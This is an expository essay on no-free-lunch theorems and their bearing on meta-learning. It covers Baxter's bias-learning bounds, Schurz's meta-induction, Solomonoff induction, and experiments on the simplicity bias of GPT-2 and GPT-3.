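In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result for algorithms that search for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value. This result is also relevant to meta-learning, because its outer loop searches for a good learning procedure.

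A search algorithm evaluates one point at a time and uses the results so far to choose the next. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem for two algorithms $a$ and $b$ as

$$\sum_f \delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_f \delta\big(k,\,c(Y(f,m,b))\big)$$

$Y(f,m,a)$ is the list of values that algorithm $a$ finds in its first $m$ evaluations of $f$, and $c$ gives that list a score. $\delta$ equals 1 if the score is $k$ and 0 otherwise, so each side of the equation counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly $k$. The two counts are equal for the same reason as in the counting proof, which is that among the functions that fit an algorithm's results so far, every value is equally common at whichever new point it tries.

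One consequence is that hill climbing, which keeps moving to a higher neighbour, is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which keeps moving to a lower one. Both are as slow as random search. If $n$ of the $|X|$ points are optimal, an algorithm needs $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ evaluations on average to find one. With a million points and one optimum, that is about 500,000 evaluations.

The theorem assumes finite sets of points and values, and it counts only evaluations of new points. An algorithm that keeps returning to one point is worse than one that moves on, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting points breaks a condition the theorem requires. An algorithm's score can depend only on the values it finds, so the theorem doesn't compare the algorithms' computing times.

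### A version without the average

The version of the no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's standard textbook proves that for every learner, there is some distribution of examples on which that learner fails and another succeeds. It doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely. Hirata (2025) formalised the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* so that a computer can check the proof.

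The proof assumes $2m$ equally likely inputs, two labels and a learner that receives $m$ examples. The learner sees at most half of the inputs. Averaged over every possible labelling, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its error over all inputs averages at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give it an expected error of 1/4 or more. Another learner that always returns this labelling makes no errors on it.

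The uniform average is only a step in this proof, and the conclusion holds whatever problems the world contains. The conclusion is also weaker, because it says only that each learner has at least one bad case, which may never occur in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider this kind of result the real lesson of the theorems. No procedure that draws conclusions from data alone can succeed in every situation where some other procedure would.

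### Sets of problems closed under permutation

A uniform average over all functions is sufficient for the search theorem but not necessary. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all search algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input has which value, for any function in the set, always gives a function that is also in the set.

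Igel and Toussaint give a small example. There are 16 functions from two binary digits to one, and four of them give the output 1 for exactly one of the four inputs. These four form a closed set, because shuffling the inputs never turns one of them into a function outside the set. If we add a single function that gives 1 for two inputs, the set is no longer closed, because shuffling the inputs can turn that function into five others that are not in the set.

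The pack of cards shows why this condition applies to search but not to prediction. All arrangements of four red and four black cards form a closed set. Knowing the totals helps a player predict the remaining colours, but it doesn't help the player find a red card sooner, because every face-down card is equally likely to be red.

Closed sets are very rare. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, counts them by grouping functions according to how many inputs they map to each value. A closed set contains all or none of each group. The 16 functions above fall into five groups, so only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of these functions are closed. For functions from three binary digits to one, the same method gives 511 closed sets out of about $10^{77}$.

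Rarity alone doesn't show that real problems escape the theorem, because real problems are not a random selection of functions. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that real search problems usually have neighbouring points, whose values can't differ by too much. On a map of temperatures, for example, the hottest place on Earth is never next to the coldest. Some shuffles of the map would put them side by side, so a realistic set of maps isn't closed under permutation, as the theorem requires. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...*, proves that a sufficiently tight limit on the length of the functions' descriptions also breaks this condition.

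When the condition fails, some algorithm does better than another by some measure. This result doesn't identify the better algorithm, and the difference may be tiny. Igel and Toussaint therefore call it a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

### What does not follow

The theorems don't imply that all learning algorithms work equally well in practice. Wolpert explicitly denied this in 1996 and said he was concerned with what anyone could prove without assumptions about the targets.

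Equal averages also don't imply that two algorithms outperform each other equally often. Wolpert points out that one may do much better on a few functions while the other does slightly better on many. An engineer who mainly wants to avoid disasters could reasonably prefer the first.

One learner can be better than another even if no learner is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on computable methods for predicting infinite sequences of binary digits. For each method, there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others, so no method is best.

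Some guarantees hold for every possible sequence. A forecaster can combine several predictors according to their past success and, over a long run, do nearly as well as the best of them. Its regret, meaning the extra loss it suffers compared with a rival on the same data, is then low. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that such methods solve Hume's problem. Wolpert disagrees, because averaged over all sequences the combined forecaster is still wrong half the time. Both results are true, but the guarantee of low regret is not much use if all the available predictors are poor.

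The theorems also don't limit how many of the problems people care about a single learner could solve. Failures elsewhere must offset a learner's successes, but those failures may all be on patternless functions that nobody needs to learn. Whether the theorems are evidence against general AI, as some critics believe, therefore depends on which problems a "general" AI is supposed to solve.

### "The world is not a uniform draw"

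The most common reply to the theorems is that the uniform average doesn't describe our world. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that using a uniform average means assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. If every labelling of the unseen inputs is equally likely, past examples carry no information about those labels. George Boole made a similar observation in 1854. If each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, we can't learn anything about the remaining balls from the colours of those we have drawn.

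On this view, the theorem shows only that all learners are equal where there is nothing to learn. That is a fair criticism of the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent, but it doesn't justify any particular learner. As Wolpert argues, saying that the world is not uniform doesn't tell us how it differs from uniform, and it could favour anti-cross-validation. Wolpert and Macready similarly argue that structure in a search problem helps only if someone knows about it and builds it into the algorithm.

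Wolpert supports this answer with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of functions. If algorithm A beats B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under the others. But this theorem is the first one in another form. A learner's expected error under a prior is a weighted average of its errors on individual functions, and a uniform average over all priors gives each function the same weight again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform average over priors needs a justification just as much as one over functions. They also doubt that it makes sense to suppose the universe draws learning problems from some objective distribution.

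Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the universe. That defends the mathematics, but it also means the theorem can't show which algorithms will work in our world.

The computer scientists Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost separated two assumptions in this reply: a weak one, that the problems we meet are not uniformly distributed, and a strong one, that we know the distribution, explicitly or implicitly, well enough to use it. The weak assumption is enough to escape the theorem, but recommending a particular learner requires something like the strong one. The natural evidence for the strong assumption is that certain learners have worked well so far. Scientists and engineers do use this evidence, and it would be unreasonable to ignore it, but Hume questioned the step of treating past success as a guide to future problems.

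### Algorithms that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer a different reply that requires no claim about the world as a whole. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a procedure that receives only data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, such as a prior or a set of candidate functions, which the user chooses for each problem. The algorithm can then be general while the model supplies the inductive bias.

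Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the function in a set $F$ that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the method's expected error exceeds that of the best function in $F$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|}{2N}}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of functions in the set and $N$ is the number of examples. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 2.6 percentage points. This holds for every distribution. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, comes equally close to the worst function in $F$. It would be strange to call the two methods equally justified when one approaches the best result the model allows and the other approaches the worst.

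This guarantee is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which gives both methods the same average error, because the guarantee only compares a method with the functions in $F$. When $F$ is small relative to the sample, the best and worst functions in it are both wrong about half the time, averaged over all possible labellings. The first method still finds nearly the best function, but that function does little better than guessing.

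Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to a flaw that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in Hume's argument. Hume assumed that every inference from experience relies on one principle, the uniformity of nature. But each inference may rely on its own assumption. Someone who reads X-rays and someone who forecasts river levels need different assumptions, and each can defend a model with knowledge of the subject, without having to show that nature as a whole is uniform.

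This is a convincing defence of standard methods, but it shows only that they will work well if the model is good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model still needs a justification, that this justification will rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, and that this eventually leads back to Hume's problem. The guarantee also assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as past ones.

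The defence is harder to apply to deep learning, where the model and the algorithm are difficult to separate. A large network can represent such a broad set of functions that the set itself expresses very little bias. Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the usual training method, a form of gradient descent, tends to find relatively simple ones. Much of the bias therefore comes from the training procedure, and nobody has written that bias down as a model that a user could inspect and defend.

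It is also little help to a learner that is meant to work without human choices. A statistician can choose a suitable set of functions for an algorithm, but once the set is fixed, the algorithm and the set together are a procedure whose only input is data, and the theorems apply to that procedure. A meta-learner could try to get its model from earlier tasks instead, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to a sequence of tasks.

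## Does learning from many tasks remove the need for prior assumptions?

*Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) presents meta-learning as a way to automatically select suitable inductive biases for a family of related problems. A theorem by Jonathan Baxter supports this view, while the corollary by Ebtekar and colleagues seems to refute it. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about how past and future tasks are related.

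### Baxter's theorem

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, represents a learner's bias by its hypothesis space, the set of functions it can choose from. A space that is too small may contain no good function, and one that is too large takes a lot of data to search. With only one task, learning the space separately makes no sense, because the ideal space would contain just the best function, and finding that function is the original problem.

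Baxter therefore gives the learner many tasks, drawn independently from one fixed distribution $p(T)$, and a family of hypothesis spaces. The learner has to pick a space that suits the whole distribution. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling "A" from all other characters is one task and telling "B" from all others is another. A preprocessing step that removes small rotations and shifts helps with every character, so a learner could learn from some characters that the step is useful and apply it to the rest.

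The quality of a space $\mathcal H$ is the loss of its best function on a task, averaged over the task distribution:

$$R(\mathcal H)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal H}R_T(f)\Big]$$

The learner can't calculate this average, because it doesn't know $p(T)$. It has only $n$ training tasks with $m$ examples each. It can calculate $\hat R(\mathcal H)$, which is the lowest training error that any function in $\mathcal H$ achieves on a task, averaged over the $n$ tasks. Baxter proves that this estimate is reliable if both $n$ and $m$ are at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ and

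$$n\ge\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_1}{\delta},\qquad m\ge\frac{256}{n\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8C_2}{\delta}$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every space in the family satisfies $R(\mathcal H)\le\hat R(\mathcal H)+\varepsilon$. Roughly, $C_1$ is the number of noticeably different spaces in the family, and $C_2$ is the number of noticeably different ways to choose one function per task when all $n$ functions must come from the same space.

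### How the examples needed per task fall

Baxter applies the theorem to a neural network in which all tasks share a set of features. The shared part has $W$ weights and computes $k$ features, and each task has its own $k+1$ weights to combine them. Together, $n$ tasks have to determine $W+(k+1)n$ weights, so each task has to supply enough data for its own weights and a share of the common ones. Up to a factor that depends on the accuracy required, the number of examples needed per task is

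$$k+1+\frac{W}{n}$$

With 10 features and 10,000 shared weights, this expression equals 10,011 for one task, 111 for a hundred tasks and 12 for ten thousand. The term for learning the features almost disappears, but the term for learning each task's own weights remains. Baxter proves a matching lower bound for a version with yes-or-no features, so in that case the formula describes a real requirement. For the features to suit new tasks as well, Baxter's bound also requires the number of training tasks to grow in proportion to $W$.

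In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (2023), Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues study classifiers that share $k$ linear features. They prove that a learner with enough tasks can find good features from only $k+2$ examples of each task, even though that is too few to learn an accurate classifier for any one of them.

Baxter's numerical conditions are much stricter than necessary in practice. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, they require at least 130,000 tasks with 6,400 examples each, however simple the family is. In an experiment Baxter describes, a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others. The theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for calculating them.

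The guarantee is also about the average over tasks, so a learned space can still be useless for some of them. Baxter bounds the share of such tasks. If the average loss $R(\mathcal H)$ is at most 0.02, the best function in the space can have a loss of 0.2 or more on at most a tenth of tasks.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of the loss, but not a small loss. If no space in the family suits the tasks, the learner will discover this but can't fix it. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias" and admits that having to make it may look like swapping one hard choice for another. He replies that choosing a family is often much easier, since an engineer only has to assume that some useful features exist and that a neural network can represent them. That is a good practical argument for meta-learning, but the learner still starts with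 a bias.

### Relaxing the assumption about tasks

According to *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026), the theory of meta-learning is still framed by Baxter's two levels of sampling, first of tasks and then of examples within each task. This framework assumes that tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is rarely true of real tasks. *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) relaxes this assumption.

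The first new bound covers tasks that come from one distribution but depend on each other. For example, if each task is to predict the result of a chess game, two games with the same player are related. The bound has the same form as the one for independent tasks, but the uncertainty about the task distribution shrinks like $\sqrt{w/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{1/n}$. Here $n$ is the number of tasks, and $w$ measures how dependent they are and equals 1 for independent tasks. With $w=4$, a learner needs four times as many tasks to reduce this uncertainty to the same level.

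Pentina and Lampert then let the task distribution change, as it would if tasks became steadily harder. A bias learned from early tasks may not suit later ones, so their learner instead chooses a transfer procedure, which uses data from each task to help solve the next. To prove anything about the next task, they have to assume that the procedure's expected performance stays the same over time, which means the relationship between neighbouring tasks has to stay useful. They consider this assumption natural, because otherwise a procedure that worked on every observed task might fail on future ones.

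A different approach is to allow a mismatch and measure it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a generalization bound that depends on how far the new environment's starting states, dynamics and rewards differ from those in training. The bound helps when someone can estimate the difference, but past tasks alone aren't enough to predict how different the next one will be.

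### No free lunch for whole tasks

Ebtekar and colleagues drop every assumption that connects one task to another. But their learner sees the complete correct function for each past task, whereas Baxter's sees only a sample of examples.

Suppose there are $N$ tasks, each one of $K$ possible functions, and the learner has seen the first $M$. According to the corollary, $K^{N-M}$ sequences of tasks fit what it has seen. Each function is the next task in exactly $K^{N-M-1}$ of those sequences, so all functions are equally common as the next task.

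The proof turns each whole task into one data point:

1. Give each of the $K$ possible functions its own number.
2. Replace each task in the sequence with the number of its function.
3. Treat the sequence as a single function, whose input is a position in the sequence and whose output is the number at that position.
4. Apply the earlier counting proof to this function. The learner has seen its outputs at $M$ inputs, so each of the $K$ outputs is equally common at the next.

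For example, with two inputs and two possible outputs there are four functions, which we can number 0 to 3. If the first two tasks were both function 3, the sequences of three tasks that fit are 3-3-0, 3-3-1, 3-3-2 and 3-3-3, and only the last continues the pattern. More tasks don't help. With 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs there are about $2\times10^{24}$ functions, and even if the first thousand tasks were all straight lines, each of those functions would come next in equally many of the sequences that fit.

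### A toy model of evolution

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution, which Clune cites as proof that an outer loop can produce intelligence. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with genes that compute a function from the numbers 0–18 to the same range. Each day brings one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged.

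Suppose the population starts with all functions in equal proportions and the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 19 survives each day, so one in 6,859 remains after three days. The survivors all give the right answers for 4, 8 and 11, but their answers to any other number are still spread evenly over all 19 possibilities. If the fourth day brings a new number, again only one in 19 survives, because the population has learned nothing about numbers it hasn't met.

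Selection here has the same effect as Bayes' rule, with the starting population as the prior. Suppose the starting population is split evenly between straight lines and polynomials of degree three or less, like the prior in the earlier example. If the fourth number is 0, about 95% of the remaining creatures survive the fourth day instead of 5%.

The model leaves out mutation because its infinite population already contains every variant. Real evolution needs mutation, but mutation and chemistry produce some variants far more often than others. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that functions computable by simple molecular machinery would have been especially common from the start. If so, evolution's first inductive bias came from physics and chemistry rather than selection.

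### Why both results are true

Baxter's theorem assumes that tasks keep coming from the same distribution, whereas the corollary counts every possible sequence of tasks, including those that change completely once training ends. If a learner's first thousand tasks are all straight lines, then under Baxter's assumption it can expect nearly all future tasks to be straight lines too. If other functions made up more than 0.3% of the distribution, the chance of drawing none of them in a thousand tasks would be less than 5%. The corollary gives a sequence that switches to some contrived cubic at task 1,001 the same weight as one that doesn't.

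For a bias to help, the tasks must not only come from a fixed distribution but also have some structure in common, which the learner's family of hypothesis spaces must be able to capture. For example, giving equal weight to every sequence of tasks is the same as drawing each task independently and uniformly from all possible functions. Baxter's theorem applies to this distribution because it is fixed, but the only spaces with a low average loss are so large that they hardly narrow the choice, and they save the learner almost no examples.

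Earlier tasks can't justify these assumptions by themselves. Adding a third level, at which a learner studies many task distributions and learns how they tend to change, doesn't remove the need for them. Each distribution becomes one data point, and the same counting argument applies to the next distribution.

### A meta-learner for coins

A coin-tossing example shows how much a learned prior can help when new tasks resemble the old ones, and how much it can hurt when they don't. Each task is a coin with its own fixed probability $\theta$ of landing heads. The learner sees one toss and then estimates the probability that the next will land heads.

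Suppose that a meta-learner has seen only coins that nearly always land the same way, some on heads and some on tails. It summarises them with a prior called Beta(0.1, 0.1), in which the probability density of $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{-0.9}(1-\theta)^{-0.9}$. This prior puts about 64% of its weight on coins that land the same way at least 99% of the time. A second learner has no experience of coins and uses a uniform prior over $\theta$, which is Beta(1, 1). After one head, a learner with a Beta($a$, $a$) prior predicts another head with probability

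$$\frac{1+a}{1+2a}$$

That is 0.917 for the meta-learner and 0.667 for the uniform prior.

We can compare the two by log loss, which is $-\log_2 q$ when the learner gave probability $q$ to the result that occurred. A learner that always predicts 50% loses 1 bit per toss. The table shows the expected loss on the second toss.

| Coin | Learned prior, Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Uniform prior |
|---|---:|---:|
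| Always heads | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Average over coins drawn from Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Fair | 1.86 | 1.08 |

The meta-learner does much better on coins like those in its training, but much worse on a fair coin, because it is confident that the second toss will repeat the first, and half the time it doesn't. It would do better on a fair coin by ignoring the first toss and saying 50%. If new coins are a mixture of fair coins and completely one-sided ones, the learned prior is better as long as fewer than about 37% are fair. The meta-learner can't learn that percentage from its training coins unless the new ones come from the same source.

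More tosses would correct the mistake. After six heads in ten tosses, the two priors give nearly equal probabilities of heads, 0.598 and 0.583. A bad prior therefore does the most harm when data are scarce, which is also when people most want a good one.

The uniform prior over $\theta$ also rests on assumptions. It treats all tosses of a coin as governed by one number, so earlier tosses are informative about later ones. The no-free-lunch average instead gives equal weight to every sequence of heads and tails. Schurz (2020) points out in *Meta-Induction* that the probability of heads then stays at 1/2 whatever came before. With the uniform prior over $\theta$, the probability of heads after two heads in a row is 3/4.

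### Schurz's meta-induction

A cautious learner could keep both priors and give more weight to whichever has predicted better so far. Schurz's answer to Hume relies on forecasters of this kind. He distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from earlier events, from meta-induction, which combines other methods' predictions according to their past success.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a short proof of the kind of guarantee involved. Suppose method $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gives probability $\nu_i(x)$ to the whole sequence of results $x$. The combined forecaster gives that sequence probability $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$, which is at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

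$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

where $L$ is the total log loss. This holds for any sequence, even one that an adversary chose. With the two coin priors at equal weights, the combined forecaster's total loss is never more than 1 bit above that of the better prior. With a thousand methods at equal weights the limit is about 10 bits, which becomes negligible per prediction over a long enough sequence. Schurz's own methods use different weights but offer a similar guarantee.

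Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, argues in two steps. First, mathematics shows, without any evidence about the world, that meta-induction is an optimal way to use the available methods. Second, experience shows that object-induction has had the best record, so meta-induction recommends it. Schurz promises only that the forecaster will do nearly as well as the best accessible method. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that this restriction is reasonable because nobody should regret doing worse than a method that already contains next year's sporting results.

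The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it covers the total loss so far. Suppose the combined forecaster sees 100 completely one-sided coins and then only fair ones. The learned prior gains a lead of about 46 bits on the first hundred, then loses about 0.77 bits of it per fair coin, so the two priors return to equal weight after roughly 60 fair coins. For most of that time, the forecaster makes the same overconfident predictions as the learned prior. Its total loss still stays within 1 bit of the better prior's, because the earlier gains offset the later losses.

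Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for meta-learning itself. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (2019) bounds the average regret of a learner that faces a sequence of tasks. But low regret doesn't mean that earlier tasks will help with later ones. *Meta-LinEXP3* (2026), which studies choices between actions with uncertain losses, finds that additional tasks improve results only if they have predictable structure. If the tasks are unrelated, total regret can keep growing in proportion to their number, in which case the learner doesn't get better at new ones.

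### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert and Schurz disagree about which comparison matters. The no-free-lunch theorem compares the average results of two methods taken separately, whereas a regret guarantee compares their results on the same sequence, which Wolpert calls a head-to-head comparison. The combined forecaster can never do much worse than any of the methods it combines, but it may do much better than one of them. Their averages over all sequences can still be equal, because the forecaster's many small losses can balance its few large gains.

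Wolpert adds that, in standard Bayesian decision theory, a head-to-head advantage is no reason to prefer a method. That is true for someone who has a prior and cares only about expected loss. But Schurz is addressing people who don't know which prior to trust, and they can sensibly want a limit on how badly they do compared with the alternatives.

Wolpert also attacks the claim that meta-induction must succeed if any method does. In the earlier card example, cross-validation, which selects the method with the best record, did worse than chance, while anti-cross-validation did better. Schurz could answer that anti-cross-validation is itself a method, so a meta-inductivist who included it would start to follow it once it had a better record. This works for any particular rival, but no practical list can include them all. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every computable predictor has a rival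 that confidently predicts the opposite, takes about as long to run, and can do better by an unlimited amount. The choice of methods and starting weights therefore acts as an inductive bias.

The two also disagree about priors. Wolpert says Schurz favours a uniform prior over frequencies, like the uniform prior over $\theta$, instead of one over sequences. He objects that statistical physics rests on a uniform prior over sequences and that thousands of experiments support it. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. Schurz is right about this, since the regret guarantee holds for each sequence separately and needs no probabilities for the sequences. Wolpert's evidence from physics also concerns systems such as magnets in equilibrium and doesn't show that every sequence a learner meets will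 lack a pattern.

A more serious difficulty is that the second step of Schurz's argument may justify too little. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg objects that a good track record supports using object-induction for the next prediction, but not adopting it as a general method. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that the step also depends on an approximation condition that doesn't hold. Schurz (2023) agrees that this condition is too strong but says a much weaker one is enough.

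Sterkenburg's objection matters for meta-learning because a general learner is supposed to be reliable on many future tasks. Even if Schurz's argument works, a meta-learner's record would only justify choosing it over the other available methods for the next task, and only until one of them had a better record.

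## Can a preference for simplicity serve every domain?

A forecaster that combines many methods can do nearly as well as the best of them, but someone has to choose the methods and their starting weights. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, proposed a choice that requires no knowledge of any particular subject. His forecaster includes every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. This weighting turns Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, into a formula, and supporters of the method see it as an inductive bias that suits every domain.

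### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a binary string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, contrast a string of a million 1s, which takes three words to describe, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits.

A program has to run on some particular computer, so the definition uses a universal machine, which can imitate any other computer using an interpreter. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 500 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs a 2,000-bit interpreter to run the first machine's programs. The string's complexity on the second machine is at most 2,500 bits. The extra 2,000 bits are the same for every string, so for long strings the choice of machine may make little difference.

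Simple strings are rare because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Among strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

A function can be simple even if its inputs are not. Lattimore and Hutter measure the complexity of a function's outputs given its inputs. For example, the last digits of a million random numbers look random, but a program that is given the numbers only has to return the last digit of each.

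### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

Solomonoff induction gives a sequence $x$ the probability

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is a universal machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. This is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ if coin tosses supply its program. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. No program in the sum may be the beginning of another, since otherwise the weights could add up to more than 1.

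To predict the next digit, the forecaster compares $M(x0)$ with $M(x1)$. After 01010101, a short program that repeats "01" forever has much more weight than a longer one that stops the pattern after the eighth digit.

The mixture has the same kind of regret guarantee as Schurz's forecasters. Suppose a rival predictor $\nu$ has a program of $\ell$ bits. The coin tosses produce those $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, and the later tosses can supply any randomness the rival needs. Therefore

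$$M(x)\ge 2^{-\ell}\,\nu(x)$$

$$\log_2\frac{1}{M(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)}\le\ell$$

The left side of the second line is the regret, which is the mixture's total extra loss in bits compared with a given program. For a 100-bit program, the regret is at most about 100 bits, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 predictions, that averages to at most about 0.01 bits per prediction.

If the rival predicts every digit perfectly, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits. Whenever the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most 100 times.

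Like Schurz's guarantee, the bound is useful only if one of the rivals predicts well. On fair coin tosses, the best program loses one bit per toss, and the mixture loses the same on average.

### Why nobody can compute it

If a program could compute the mixture's predictions, a slightly longer program could print, at every step, whichever digit the mixture gave the lower probability. If this second program had 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss on its output could never exceed 1,000 bits. But the mixture would give each of those digits a probability of at most one half, so it would lose at least one bit per digit and exceed that limit by the 1,001st digit. Because of this contradiction, no program can compute the mixture.

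The underlying obstacle is the halting problem. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general method can identify them all. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each one's weight when its output matches the data. The estimate of $M(x)$ rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how far below that value it still is.

Even a rough approximation is extremely slow. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one that gives each program of $n$ bits a $2^{-n}$ share of the computing time. It can compete with any program that is both short and fast, but competing with a 100-bit program takes about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, times as much computation as the program itself.

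### Does this answer the no-free-lunch theorems?

Lattimore and Hutter argue that a preference for simplicity can serve every domain, at least in principle, because a general-purpose learner needs a bias towards structure but not towards any particular kind of structure. They first replace the uniform average in Wolpert's theorem with Solomonoff's prior. They then consider yes-or-no labels for all inputs of $n$ digits, with only a fixed number of inputs left unlabelled. They prove that, for large enough $n$, some algorithm has an expected error below one half.

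The proof uses a single pattern, in which all the labels so far are 1 and the algorithm predicts 1 for the rest. The function that always returns 1 keeps at least a fixed share of the prior as $n$ grows, while functions that return 1 until the last few inputs and then change lose nearly all their weight. In every other case the algorithm can do at least as well as chance. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", and it shows only that the average is no longer exactly one half.

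Their other result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest function consistent with the training data. Suppose the training examples are a small random share of a large set of inputs that is easy to describe. If the true function has complexity $K$ and there are $N$ examples, the error on the remaining inputs is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K}{N}$$

With a 100-bit function and 10,000 examples, this is 2%. The full bound also contains constants of around 100 to 500 bits, which could add several percentage points here.

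A preference for simplicity can't make up for unrepresentative examples. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's illustrations, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the correct answer is the first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", which is wrong for the other eight. With randomly chosen examples, the learner would probably find the right rule.

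Lattimore and Hutter accept that the preference for simplicity is still a bias. They prove that a single learner could master every sufficiently simple problem, given enough suitable data and unlimited computation. Whether real problems are simple enough, and whether practical learners have anything like this preference, are empirical questions.

### Evidence from data and language models

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data and neural networks both favour simplicity. They began by compressing a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. When they shuffled the text and used the same method, the compressed size rose to 837 megabytes. Shuffling a collection of speech recordings increased its compressed size from 8.36 to 9.69 gigabytes. Shuffling changes only the order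 of the symbols, so the difference must come from structure in the data.

This rules out the idea that such data are uniformly random, but few people believed that. It takes more evidence to show that unrelated kinds of data share a structure that one learner can use. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network designed for images. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, with each row turned into a picture that had one pixel for each feature. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about images did not help.

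They then calculated how large the network's error on new rows could be. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the expected error of the trained network $h$, $\hat R(h)$ is its training error, $n$ is the number of examples, and $K(h)$ is the length of a self-contained description of the network. A compressed file gives an upper limit on this length. For example, if a network compresses to 2,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples, its expected error is at most 12 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

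Goldblum and colleagues found that these bounds nearly matched the measured test errors and concluded that simplicity almost entirely explains why the network generalised. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they obtained compressible networks by restricting training to between 250 and 2,000 adjustable directions and rounding the resulting values. The experiment shows that very simple networks can fit these tables, but not that ordinary training would find such networks, or that an image network does as well on tabular data as a method designed for it.

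To measure the preference more directly in language models, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions using only the number 2, the position $i$, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The expression $(2+i)\times i$, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the expression needed to produce it. The largest version gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had trained on human text, which contains plenty of simple number sequences.

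To separate the effect of architecture from that of training, Goldblum and colleagues also generated 100,000 binary sequences of length 100 from each of several GPT-2 models, both trained and untrained. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Uniformly random sequences had a mean complexity of 98.36.

| GPT-2 model | Untrained | Trained |
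|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models' preference for simplicity is statistically certain but tiny, at less than 0.4 of a digit. Training on human text had an effect at least a hundred times larger. The measure may understate the initial bias, because it detects only exact repetition. Still, on this evidence, most of a language model's preference for simple sequences comes from its training data.

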